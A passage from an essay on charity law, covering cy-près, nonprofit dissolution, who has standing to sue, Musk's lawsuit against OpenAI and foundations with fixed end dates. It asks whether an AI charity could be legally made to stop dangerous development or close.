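Success can also make a purpose obsolete. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people who had escaped it. While the Massachusetts court was considering whether the gifts were valid, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Some of Jackson's heirs argued that his purpose had been achieved and that the money should go to them.

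The court disagreed. Jackson had wanted his trustees to form a permanent organization, and he had not said that their work should end with slavery. The court described his immediate purpose as moral education and his ultimate aim as improving the lives of Black Americans, and abolition had not fully achieved either. It also relied on English precedents. When leprosy had nearly vanished from England, a court turned a hospital for lepers into a general infirmary. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, a fund dating from 1670 for freeing poor slaves paid to educate freed people.

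A court official then examined two proposals for the $10,000 fund. Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the role wanted to spend part of it on an anti-slavery newspaper. The official thought the paper would do very little for the people Jackson had meant to help, and recommended giving the whole fund to a society that ran schools for freed people. The court agreed. The remaining $1,049.90 of the $2,000 fund went to poor Black residents of Boston and the surrounding area, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

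The trustees were still arguing in Counsel Stack's *Attorney General v. Garrison*, the 1869 sequel. Four of them wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on another cause, but the court held that its decree required the money to go to the schools. The trustees therefore lost much of their discretion when the court redirected the money, even though Jackson had let them spend it "without any responsibility to any one".

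Cy-près can end a particular fund while keeping its property in charitable use. In 1928 a British banker gave about £500,000 to help pay off the national debt. The fund grew enormously over almost a century but remained tiny beside the debt. The parties disagreed in court over whether its purpose was to discharge the debt or only to reduce it, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. A later judgment on BAILII, a free archive of British cases, explains that the High Court decided discharge was the main purpose. Because the fund had no hope of achieving that, the court redirected it to reducing the debt, a more modest purpose that would spend all the money and end the fund. WTLR's law report *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024) describes how the Court of Appeal upheld this decision and rejected using the money for general charitable work.

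### When a trust does end

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Evans v. Abney* (1970) shows what happens when a court finds no broader purpose to serve. In his 1911 will, Senator Augustus Bacon of Georgia left land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the park could no longer exclude Black people. Black residents and Georgia's attorney general then asked the state courts to use cy-près to remove the racial restriction and keep the park open.

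The Georgia courts refused, concluding that segregation was an essential part of Bacon's plan and that he would have preferred no park to an integrated one. He had written that "under no circumstances" should the land have any other use, and had explained at length why he wanted the races to remain separate. The trust failed and the land went to his heirs, although his will contained no clause for that event. The Supreme Court held that this result did not violate the Constitution.

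This would be harder to repeat in a state with section 413, where property given for a failed charitable purpose does not go back to the donor's family. Lopez thinks the section favors the public interest too much, and wants courts to presume that donors cared only about the purpose they named. More trusts would then end, which for an AI charity could be worse than redirection, because the property would no longer be held for charity and model weights could pass to private owners with no duty to consider the public.

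A founder who wants a charity to close under some condition therefore needs to write that condition down. The Massachusetts court contrasted Jackson's anti-slavery gifts with an earlier trust to support the pastor of a church "so long as" the congregation kept to a particular faith. That trust ended when the congregation stopped meeting the condition, and the court said it would not have ended without those words. In the same will, Jackson left $5,000 for a women's rights campaign, which he wanted the trustees to continue only until women had equal rights with men. The court held that this gift was not charitable because it aimed to change the law, but recognized that Jackson had given it an end point that his anti-slavery gifts lacked.

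An AI charity's founders could write a similar limit, such as "so long as the charity's research does not create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe". They would also have to say who decides when the risk is unacceptable and who then receives the property. Naming another charity as the recipient avoids the time limit in section 413, but a clause that transfers all the property would also transfer the model weights. If the founders want the weights deleted, they should say so separately.

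### When the purpose itself does harm

Under English law, a court may redirect a charity's property if the original purpose has stopped being charitable in law because it is "useless or harmful to the community". This is one of the occasions for redirection listed in section 62 of the Charities Act 2011, in the part headed *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022). Section 61 requires trustees to take steps towards redirection when it is called for, even if nobody has complained. Under section 67, the court or the Charity Commission, the regulator, chooses a new purpose by considering the spirit of the gift, closeness to the original purpose, and what would be suitable and effective today.

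Section 62 gives no test for deciding whether a purpose is harmful. The leading example of a court deciding that question is the House of Lords' *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947). The society campaigned to ban experiments on living animals, a cause English courts had accepted as charitable since the 1890s. In 1895 a judge had declined to decide whether the community would benefit if such campaigns succeeded, reasoning that it was enough that the campaigners meant to benefit it. Half a century later, the society claimed a tax exemption on about £2,877 of investment income, which the tax authorities contested.

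The commissioners who first heard the case took extensive evidence on what animal experiments had contributed to medicine. The society offered no evidence that abolition would benefit the public. The commissioners found that any moral benefit was "far outweighed" by the damage to medical research and public health, but they allowed the exemption because they felt bound by the 1895 decision. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overruled that decision by four votes to one.

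In *Antivivisection and Charity*, Radan identifies two reasons for the ruling. The society's main aim was to change the law, which made it political, and its success would do more harm than good. Lord Wright rejected the argument that judges can't compare moral and material benefits, observing that statesmen do so constantly. He weighed enormous medical advances against "a vague and problematical moral elevation". Lord Simonds added that a purpose can be charitable in one age and not in another.

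The society would probably have lost on the political ground alone, so the case is imperfect authority for closing a harmful charity. The decision also didn't close the society. It removed the society's tax exemption, but Lord Wright stressed that the society was still free to campaign by lawful means. In 2013 Radan described a resolution the society had passed in 1898 as still guiding its work. A finding of harm can change an organization's status and redirect property it holds on charitable trust, while leaving its members free to carry on the same activity with other money.

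A court considering an AI charity would also find the harm harder to weigh. The commissioners had decades of completed medical research to examine, whereas the court would have to compare predictions about advanced AI. One expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 30%, and neither could point to a previous AGI as evidence. The English test is most likely to help after serious harm has occurred, or when even the charity's own directors expect it.

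American law has no close equivalent to the English provision. Section 413 does not list harm as a ground for redirection. Dangerous work can still be possible, and it becomes unlawful only when a law or an order forbids it. The best argument under the section would be that the purpose has become impracticable. Magallanes explains that impracticability includes cases where literal compliance would "defeat or substantially impair" the purposes of the trust. But this argument requires a wider purpose that the dangerous work would defeat.

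A charity can also lose its tax exemption for acting against public policy. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court let the IRS revoke the exemption of a university that banned interracial dating. The Court said that courts should deny an institution charitable status only when there is no doubt that its conduct violates a fundamental public policy. The United States has no settled policy against building AGI. Even without its exemption, the university stayed open, as the anti-vivisection society had.

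The more promising American remedy is fiduciary duty, which legally requires the people in charge of a charity to act loyally and carefully for its purpose. This duty can require them to stop a harmful activity even if the purpose has not failed.

### Charities formed as corporations

OpenAI's charity is a nonprofit corporation, so trust rules apply to it only in part. Tait quotes the official comment on section 413, which says that the section does not control gifts made outside a trust, though courts often borrow its principles. Another model statute, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, extends cy-près and deviation to funds held by nonprofit corporations. Nearly every state has adopted it, but it mainly covers restrictions that donors attach to particular gifts. If someone gave OpenAI's charity $10 million solely for research on one safety technique, these rules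 would govern a change to that restriction, but not necessarily a decision to stop building AI.

That decision depends more on corporate law and on the corporation's certificate, its founding document. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by lawyers, nonprofit representatives, former OpenAI employees and others, opposed OpenAI's earlier plan to remove the charity's control over the company. In support, it quoted the rule that an action is beyond a charity's powers if it "poses a palpable and identifiable threat" to its charitable goals. The same rule could apply to a training run that seriously endangered the public.

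However, the Delaware court said that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' decisions that appear valid. A board that carefully considered whether to stop dangerous work would therefore be fairly safe from a legal challenge if it stopped, and might be fairly safe if it carried on. The duty gives willing directors good grounds to stop, but it would force reluctant ones to stop only in a clear case, and only if someone with the right to sue did so.

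California courts have sometimes held charitable corporations to their purposes much as they would hold a trust. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a nonprofit corporation leased out its hospital and planned to use the rent for clinics. A California appeals court ruled that it could not abandon the hospital in favor of clinics, even though clinics were also a charitable activity, because operating a hospital was the corporation's purpose. The case is a problem for anyone who wants an AI charity to stop, because its directors could breach their duty by giving up its central activity.

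### Is building AGI the purpose or only a means?

Under the certificate quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, the charity's legal purpose is OpenAI's mission: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The letter argues that building AGI is only one way to do this, and quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's Charter also says the company will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome.

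The wording quoted in the letter better fits the view that building is a means, because it describes what should be true of AGI and does not require OpenAI to create it. There is some evidence for the opposite view. The Charter states that OpenAI will try to build AGI directly and that it has to be at the cutting edge to be effective. The charity's original 2015 certificate described its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. OpenAI has also spent most of its existence building models, which matters if a court takes the same approach as in the hospital case.

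The choice changes the legal result in some situations but not in all of them.

| Event | If building AGI is a means | If building AGI is the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work becomes too dangerous | The purpose survives, and the directors may have a duty to stop building | An English court could find the purpose harmful; an American court has no clear ground for cy-près |
| A law bans building AGI | The charity must stop building but can pursue its purpose in other ways | The purpose is unlawful, so a court can redirect the property |
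| A careful rival builds AGI first | The charity can help to spread the benefits | The purpose probably survives, since the charity could still build its own |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | The purpose survives | The purpose survives |

If building AI is only a means to the charity's purpose, a dangerous training run is like a treatment that has begun to harm a hospital's patients. The hospital should stop the treatment, but it can stay open. OpenAI's charity could likewise stop the training and instead pay for safety research, press for regulation or help a more careful developer. Directors who believed that further training would probably leave humanity worse off could not use the revenue or prestige it would bring to reconcile it with their duty.

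The case is harder when a board thinks its own work is dangerous but expects a less careful rival to do worse. A court would probably defer to the board's decision to continue if the directors were honest and well informed. The duty to stop is therefore strongest when the danger comes from the charity's own system and would exist whatever its rivals did.

If nobody can make AGI beneficial, OpenAI's charitable purpose would be impossible when taken literally. But a court could reasonably interpret that purpose to include preventing the creation of harmful AGI, which the charity could still pursue. If the court rejected that interpretation, it could use cy-près to redirect the charity's property to a similar purpose, such as reducing the risks of less advanced AI. Neither purpose would require OpenAI to build anything, but the charity's property would remain in use.

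If the charity's purpose is to build AI, the directors are in a worse position, because they want to stop the very activity the charity exists to carry out. In England they could seek redirection on the ground of harm, and might have a duty to. In the United States they would have to show that the purpose was impracticable, which is difficult while the company keeps training more capable models. They would have a much better case if the law banned that training.

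A court that put closeness first could then perversely give the property to another developer, because the purpose closest to building AGI is building some other kind of advanced AI. The court in Jackson's case took a better approach by focusing on the people he had wanted to help rather than on the newspaper. A judge who did the same here would probably choose safety research or the fair distribution of AI's benefits.

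Even that might not stop the work. Cy-près applies to charitable property, and the main property of OpenAI's charity is its stake in OpenAI Group, a separate for-profit company. If a court transferred the stake to another charity, the company would still have its staff, chips and models, and it would carry on unless the new owner chose to stop it.

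## Who can make a charity close, and who can stop it from closing?

A charity's directors can usually vote to close it without asking a court to find that its purpose has failed. But others may be able to delay or block the closure, and very few people can force directors to close a charity against their will.

### How a nonprofit corporation dissolves

OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its dissolution. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* and the sections that follow it, a majority of the directors in office can dissolve a nonprofit corporation that has no voting members. If its members elect the board or have a right to vote on dissolution, a majority of them must also approve. Members can also dissolve the corporation without the board if all those entitled to vote agree in writing. After dissolution,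 the corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if a court allows, to pay its debts, settle lawsuits and dispose of its property, but it may not carry on its business.

These sections don't require the directors to tell the attorney general before they dissolve a charity. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* also lists no requirement that a charity notify the attorney general before selling its assets. Delaware's attorney general can still go to court to protect charitable property, but has to learn of the plan in time.

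A California nonprofit corporation that decides to dissolve must send the attorney general a copy of its decision "forthwith", according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 6611*. The California Attorney General's guide *Dissolution* explains that a charity must then ask the attorney general for a letter waiving any objection to its plans for its assets. The request must give the reasons for closing, name the charities that will receive the assets, and show that their purposes are the same as or similar to its own. The state will not register the dissolution without this letter. The board can instead petition a court, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 6617*.

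The waiver concerns where the assets go and isn't a general power to veto a closure, but an attorney general who dislikes the plan can delay the process. A charity formed in another state, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, doesn't need the waiver. But to withdraw its California registration, it must account for the charitable assets it holds in California or has received from there, and either propose a California recipient for them or explain why they should go elsewhere.

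Federal tax law also requires a tax-exempt charity to dedicate its remaining assets to exempt or public purposes when it dissolves. If the OpenAI Foundation dissolved, its stake in OpenAI Group would therefore normally go to another charity. As with a transfer under cy-près, that would not stop the company. A foundation board that wanted to stop AI development would have to use its control of the company before any dissolution.

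A vote to close is not final either. In Delaware, the resolution to dissolve can let the board abandon the dissolution later without asking the members again. The 2005 text of California's law published by Justia allows a charity to revoke its decision until it distributes any assets. A California charity must cease its activities while it winds up, but Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 6613* exempts those "necessary to carry out its purposes". A hospital needs this exception to look after its remaining patients, but an AI charity could use it to argue that another training run was necessary to its mission.

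### How Sweet Briar College stayed open

Sweet Briar is a women's college in rural Virginia. Indiana Fletcher Williams, who died in 1900, left her plantation to found it as a memorial to her daughter. On March 3, 2015, the college announced that its board had voted to close it that August because of "insurmountable financial challenges". The college had an endowment of roughly $85 million, but donors had restricted the use of much of it.

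Alumnae formed a group called Saving Sweet Briar and began raising money. At the end of March, Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county, sued the college in the name of the state. She argued that the college could not use donations solicited for its operation to close it. She also argued that Williams's will had made the college a trustee of the property, so the directors could not abandon the trust's purpose without a court's permission. Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, opposed her, arguing that a county attorney had no authority to bring the trust claim.

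In April, a local judge barred the college for 60 days from spending the solicited donations on closing. But he refused to halt the closure, reasoning that trust law could not apply to a corporation. On June 9, Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that he was wrong, because a corporation can be a trustee. It sent the case back without deciding whether Sweet Briar was a trustee or whether it had to stay open.

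The parties settled less than two weeks later, with Herring's help. Saving Sweet Briar promised $12 million for the coming year, and Herring agreed to release restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. New leaders replaced the president and most of the board. The college reopened that autumn and was still teaching students ten years later.

No court ever ruled that Sweet Briar's directors had acted unlawfully in voting to close the college. The lawsuit gave the alumnae time to raise money and negotiate for control of the board. If directors voted to close an AI charity, opponents could try the same approach. Investors, employees or a government might offer new directors and, unlike the alumnae, many billions of dollars. A judge might also order the charity to preserve its property until the case ended, which would prevent it from deleting any model weights it held.

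Sweet Briar is a weaker precedent for a closure on safety grounds. Its directors decided to close the college because they thought it would run out of money, so $12 million removed much of their reason. Money would not address the concerns of directors who thought their charity's work was dangerous. Opponents of the closure would have to replace the directors or persuade a court that they were wrong.

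### Why a court refused to let a hospital close

Directors can also lose because of how they reached their decision. In 1999, the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a charity founded in 1869, decided to close the hospital and sell its buildings to a cancer center and a property developer for about $41 million. It planned to spend the proceeds on clinics in poorer parts of New York. State law requires a charity to get a court's permission before selling all or nearly all of its assets. The charity must show that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale will promote its purposes.

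In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), the attorney general opposed the sale and the court refused it on both grounds. The directors had learned how much the land was worth, decided to sell, and only then worked out a new mission that the money could serve. The court thought they should first have asked whether the hospital's existing mission still made sense. They had also not properly considered other hospitals interested in keeping the hospital going. One of them, Lenox Hill, took it over the next year.

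The directors would have had a much stronger case for closing the hospital if they had first studied their mission and concluded that clinics would serve it better, since the court didn't say that a hospital must stay open forever. Directors of an AI charity who might want to close it should therefore weigh the dangers against the mission, and record how they did so, before negotiating with anyone who would gain from the closure.

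If a charity deleted valuable model weights, an attorney general could also call the deletion a waste of charitable property. The hospital's directors could at least point to $41 million for new charitable work, but deletion brings in nothing. The best answer from the AI charity's directors would be that nobody could own the weights safely, and they would need good evidence for that.

### Who can force a charity to stop?

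To sue, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. Shareholders can sue a company's directors because shareholders own the company. A charity has no owners, and if any member of the public could sue, directors might spend the charity's money defending themselves against people who merely disagreed with them. American law therefore gives the job of suing a charity's directors mainly to the attorney general.

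California once let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. That changed with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling. A minority of the college's trustees had sued to stop it from becoming a conventional medical school. The state's Supreme Court allowed the suit because attorneys general can't watch every charity, and because trustees are few and have a duty to manage the charity properly.

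California's statute on charitable corporations now lets a director, officer or member sue over a breach of a charitable trust. Anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets can also sue, as can anyone with the attorney general's permission. A director who disagrees with the majority is probably the best-placed private enforcer, because directors can see what the charity is doing. The majority might then remove that director, but California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that directors who lose their seats after suing can continue the case.

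Donors have a weaker position. Under the traditional rule, they kept no legal interest in money they had given. As the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025), "Without a binding legal contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert". Some courts have relaxed this rule. In a 2005 case, a California court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart surgery that it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The gift was to pass to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet its terms. Since 2012, the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* has listed the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

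The people a charity serves usually can't sue unless they have a "special interest", meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public. Courts are most willing to find one when the group is small and well defined. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the court let poor elderly widows in the Georgetown area of Washington sue over a plan to close a home that existed for women like them. But OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, so almost nobody can claim a greater interest in its mission than anyone else.

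Even a person with standing to sue may not be able to get a court to close a charity. A court asked to stop a breach would usually order the directors to obey the charity's purpose, repay money or resign. Attorneys general can ask courts to dissolve charities for serious misconduct, but judges are reluctant to do so. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit, over its leaders' misuse of its money. In 2022, a judge let most of the case continue but rejected this "corporate death penalty", reasoning that less drastic remedies could deal with the harm. The judge was right that closing an organization punishes members who did nothing wrong. But a promise to close has little force if courts will always prefer milder remedies.

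### How closely do attorneys general watch?

The attorney general's power matters only if the office has staff with time to use it. Lott and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the state offices that oversee charities. They counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff nationwide, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time position. The United States had more than a million public charities at the time, or around 3,000 per staff member.

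States don't report their enforcement in a common format, so a reliable national enforcement rate is hard to calculate. Legal scholars have long observed that state charity regulators concentrate on fraud in fundraising and on insiders who take a charity's money. Those cases have identifiable victims and a paper trail. A claim that a laboratory should have stopped training a model would require technical experts, access to confidential tests and probably years of litigation against a very rich opponent.

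Even states with few staff to oversee charities may still scrutinize one as prominent as OpenAI's. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated its restructuring and in 2025 extracted commitments from OpenAI. Attorneys general are more likely to miss a slow change at a small AI charity that nobody is watching, or one that a large charity makes in private. They are also elected in most states, including Delaware and California, so one who forced a major employer to close would have to defend the lost jobs and tax revenue to voters.

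### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt by a private person to hold an AI developer to its charitable purpose. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by becoming a profit-seeking business that kept its technology secret.

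The claim depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create one if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

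OpenAI (2025) then argued that Musk had no standing because he hadn't made the cash donations himself. He had paid through OpenAI's temporary sponsor and through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsors legally own the money but normally follow the donor's advice about where to send it. In January 2026 the judge rejected this argument, holding that Musk could sue as the person who had created the alleged trust, and that ruling otherwise would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce their terms. She left it to a trial to decide whether he had attached the conditions.

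Her ruling on standing is encouraging for donors who want to enforce a promise. But she is a federal trial judge interpreting California law, and California's courts don't have to follow her interpretation. The ruling also helps only donors who can show they gave for a specific purpose. Someone who gave to OpenAI because of its stop-and-assist clause, but didn't mention the clause at the time, would struggle to prove that it was a condition of the gift.

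The three-week trial did not settle any of this. Musk had three years to sue from the date he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged breach, so his claim was too late if that date was before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had sent Musk the proposed terms for its for-profit arm in 2018 and set up the arm in 2019. Musk replied that the change was gradual, and that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the limits on investors' profits were removed.

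On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the related claim against Microsoft. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the result "substantive", while Musk's lawyer stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer was right on that point, because the court never decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it.

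Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He may struggle, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, because appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when Musk should have known about the breach. The judge also said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

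The time limit is a particular problem for enforcing a stop commitment. Suppose a developer softens its promise in 2027, softens it again in 2029 and drops it in 2031. A donor who sues in 2027 will struggle to show that a small change in wording is a breach, but if the donor waits until 2031, a court may be persuaded that the breach began in 2027 and the deadline has passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such claims, which is another reason private enforcers are a poor substitute for the attorney general.

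Even if Musk had won everything he sought in his lawsuit, it would not have stopped OpenAI from building AI. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to its charity, its two top executives removed and its for-profit structure dismantled. OpenAI could have continued the same research as a nonprofit.

### Who would want to sue?

Musk had an unusual combination of standing, money and motive. OpenAI's lawyers attributed the lawsuit to his ownership of xAI, a rival AI company. A rival may be the only private party willing to pay for years of litigation, and its claim can be right even if its motive is selfish. But a rival would want a competitor to close whether or not the competitor's work was dangerous, so a court has reason to be suspicious of its evidence.

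| Who | Can they usually sue over a charity's purpose? | Reason to fight a closure | Reason to enforce a promise to close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general | Yes | Jobs, services and tax revenue | Public safety, if the evidence is strong |
| Dissenting director | Yes, in California | Belief in the work | Conscience and access to the evidence |
| Donor | Sometimes | Attachment to the institution | Belief in the promise, but no money back |
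| Employees and customers | Rarely | Loss of pay, stock or a service | Personal conviction |
| Rival developer | Only with some separate standing, such as a past gift | Usually none | Commercial gain |
| General public | No | Loss of a useful product | Safety, shared among everyone |

The people who would lose from a closure tend to be organized and to know exactly what they would lose. Sweet Briar's alumnae could find one another, and each cared a great deal about the college. The benefit of closing a dangerous AI developer would be spread over everyone. If a closure were worth $20 to each of 300 million people, or $6 billion in total, a $20 million lawsuit to enforce it would be worthwhile for the group, but no individual would pay for it to gain $20. If 5,000 employees each stood to lose $1 million in stock, they would have good reason to pay for lawyers on the other side.

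A founder could reduce this imbalance by choosing an enforcer in advance. If a gift over names a safety organization to receive the charity's property when the trigger is met, that organization has a financial reason to watch for the trigger and a good claim to standing. Similarly, another medical school stood to receive the gift to UCLA if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. But the safety organization would gain most if the property kept its value, so it would have a reason to oppose deleting the weights. It might also declare the trigger met too early. The founder would do better to leave the organization a fixed sum of money and let someone with nothing to gain decide whether the trigger has been met.

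## Do organisations with a fixed end date actually end?

A promise to close on a fixed date avoids one difficulty, because nobody has to judge whether the date has arrived. The promise can still fail if the people in charge can move the date and carrying on has become more attractive since they chose it. Several large foundations have closed as their donors wished, and hundreds of investment companies have returned their investors' money at the end of their fixed terms. But legislators have renewed most of the public agencies whose legal authority was about to expire.

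### Foundations that spend everything

Many charitable foundations invest their money and give away roughly what it earns, so they can last forever. A spend-down foundation gives away its capital too, and then closes.

Julius Rosenwald, president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, was the first major American donor to set a time limit on his foundation. In April 1928 he gave it more Sears stock and told its board to spend everything within 25 years of his death, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*. In his experience, trustees liked to hold on to a fund's capital and even add to it, and organizations that lasted indefinitely became bureaucratic. He also limited most trustees to six consecutive years on the board.

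Rosenwald died in January 1932, so the fund had until early 1957 to close. It closed in 1948, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007) attributes the early closure to the Depression. The fund held only Sears stock, whose price fell from $190 in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, and it needed money from the Carnegie and Rockefeller charities to survive. JTA's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30* (1948) put its total spending at about $22.5 million.

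John M. Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, never drafted a sunset clause for his foundation, Sommerfeld (2001) reported in *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*. Instead, he relied on his trustees, mostly business associates about a generation younger than he was, and told them to spend the money within their working lifetimes. Olin wanted to promote free enterprise and worried that later trustees would abandon the cause. Henry Ford II had resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1977, complaining that the foundation showed little interest in the system that had produced its wealth.

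Olin died in 1982, but his trustees could not plan a closing date while his widow was alive, because the foundation would receive whatever remained of her half of the estate. When she died in 1993, it received another $100 million. The trustees then agreed to close between 2004 and 2009. After the foundation's president died in 2000, they aimed for the end of 2005, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, by the foundation's director, James Piereson. The foundation closed that year. Piereson wrote that some friends had likened the plan to suicide, and that the trustees had "no choice" because their donor required it. Without a written clause, they could probably have found a way to continue. They closed because Olin had picked people who shared his aims and who, Piereson wrote, believed they were doing the right thing.

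The largest foundation to have closed on purpose is Atlantic Philanthropies. Its founder, Chuck Feeney, made a fortune from duty-free shops and had irrevocably given nearly all of it to the foundation by the mid-1980s. In 1999 he proposed that Atlantic last another 20 to 30 years. *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) reports that the board liked the idea but took no vote. One trustee recalled that a resolution seemed "almost beside the point" because Atlantic was already spending too fast to last. In 2002 the board settled on a shorter life, again without a formal resolution, with the last grants to be committed by 2016 and the foundation to close by 2020. Atlantic met both dates, having given away more than $8 billion, according to its own account, *Our Story*. Feeney signed the dissolution papers himself, according to Oechsli's *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*.

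The trustee's remark about spending is easy to check. Atlantic had nearly $4 billion in 2002, expected to earn 5.6% a year and planned to give away about $400 million a year, so its money would last about 15 years. If it had given away only $200 million a year, 5% of its original capital, it would have earned about $224 million in the first year and never run out. Its rate of spending did more to determine its lifespan than the announcement did, and each large grant made the decision to close harder to reverse.

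The trustees also had to decide whether anything should outlive the foundation. Harvey Dale, its first chief executive, suggested keeping some hard-to-sell investments and passing them to another institution when the foundation closed, since they might earn more if held longer. Another trustee objected that this was "shadow perpetuity". The same objection applies to an AI developer that closes on schedule but leaves its models to a successor.

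Atlantic also prepared for its end in ways that would have made a reversal awkward. It moved its money out of investments that might take years to recover from a fall, and it planned its exit from programs and countries. Staff needed time to find other jobs. Atlantic closed programs and offices in stages from 2011 (Lurie, 2020, *Operating for Limited Life*), so there was little left to save by the final years.

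The Gates Foundation, which has the most ambitious end date, has already changed its plans several times. According to Gates's letter *My new deadline*, its first charter, in 2000, provided for closure several decades after he and Melinda Gates died. In 2006 the foundation announced that it would spend everything within 50 years of the death of the last of its three trustees. A later plan shortened this to 20 years after Bill Gates's death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter*. In May 2025 Gates replaced that with a calendar date, December 31, 2045. He expects the foundation to have spent more than $200 billion by then, but nothing in his letter prevents him from changing the date again.

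In all four cases, the changes brought the end closer. The donors had already given most of the money away or intended to, so they had no financial reason to keep the foundation going, and they wanted to see results. Trustees had less personal reason to hurry, but those at Olin and Rosenwald still closed the foundations, long after the donors had died. But four famous examples can't show how often such plans succeed, because a foundation that quietly drops its end date attracts far less attention than one that closes.

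Few foundations choose a limited life. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), a survey of American family foundations, found that 13% had decided to limit their lifespan, up from 9% in both 2015 and 2020. Another 28% had decided to last forever, 26% revisited the question periodically and 32% had not decided. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Global Trends and Strategic Time Horizons in Philanthropy 2022* (2022), an international survey of 133 organisations, found that 16% were time-limited and 74% were perpetual. More than a third of the time-limited ones had started as perpetual.

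Newer foundations seem more willing to close. An earlier survey, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Strategic Time Horizons* (2020), found that nearly half of the organizations founded in the 2010s started with an end date, compared with about 20% of those founded in the 1980s. But most of the newer foundations have not yet had to carry out these plans. In the 2022 survey, 52% of organizations said that their founder's intent determined how long they would last, while only 26% pointed to a charter or bylaws. Many of the plans may therefore depend on later trustees respecting the founder's wishes, as Olin's did.

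### Companies that must give the money back

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), or blank-check company, sells shares to the public before it has any business. Its organizers, called sponsors, then typically have 18 to 24 months to find a private company and merge with it, according to Skadden's *De-SPAC Transaction Trends in 2023* (2023). A SPAC that has not merged by the date in its charter must liquidate unless its shareholders approve an extension.

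While the sponsors search, the investors' money sits in a separate trust account, usually in short-term government debt. Stock exchange rules require a SPAC to put at least 90% of the money it raises there. Investors commit their money before the sponsors have said what they will buy, so they want to know it will still be there if the search fails. The sponsors, however, usually receive about a fifth of the shares for very little money, and those shares become worthless if the SPAC liquidates. Without the trust account, they would be tempted to spend whatever money was left on one more attempt at a deal.

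The system was severely tested when the market collapsed after 613 SPACs went public in 2021. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SPAC Promoters Lost $1B+ in 2022, and There's More Pain to Come* (2022) counted 129 liquidations in 2022, worth nearly $45 billion. The largest, run by the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman, returned $4 billion to investors. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Market Review December 2022* counted 75 liquidations in December alone. Many of those SPACs closed before their deadline, partly because a new federal tax on share buybacks was due to take effect in January.

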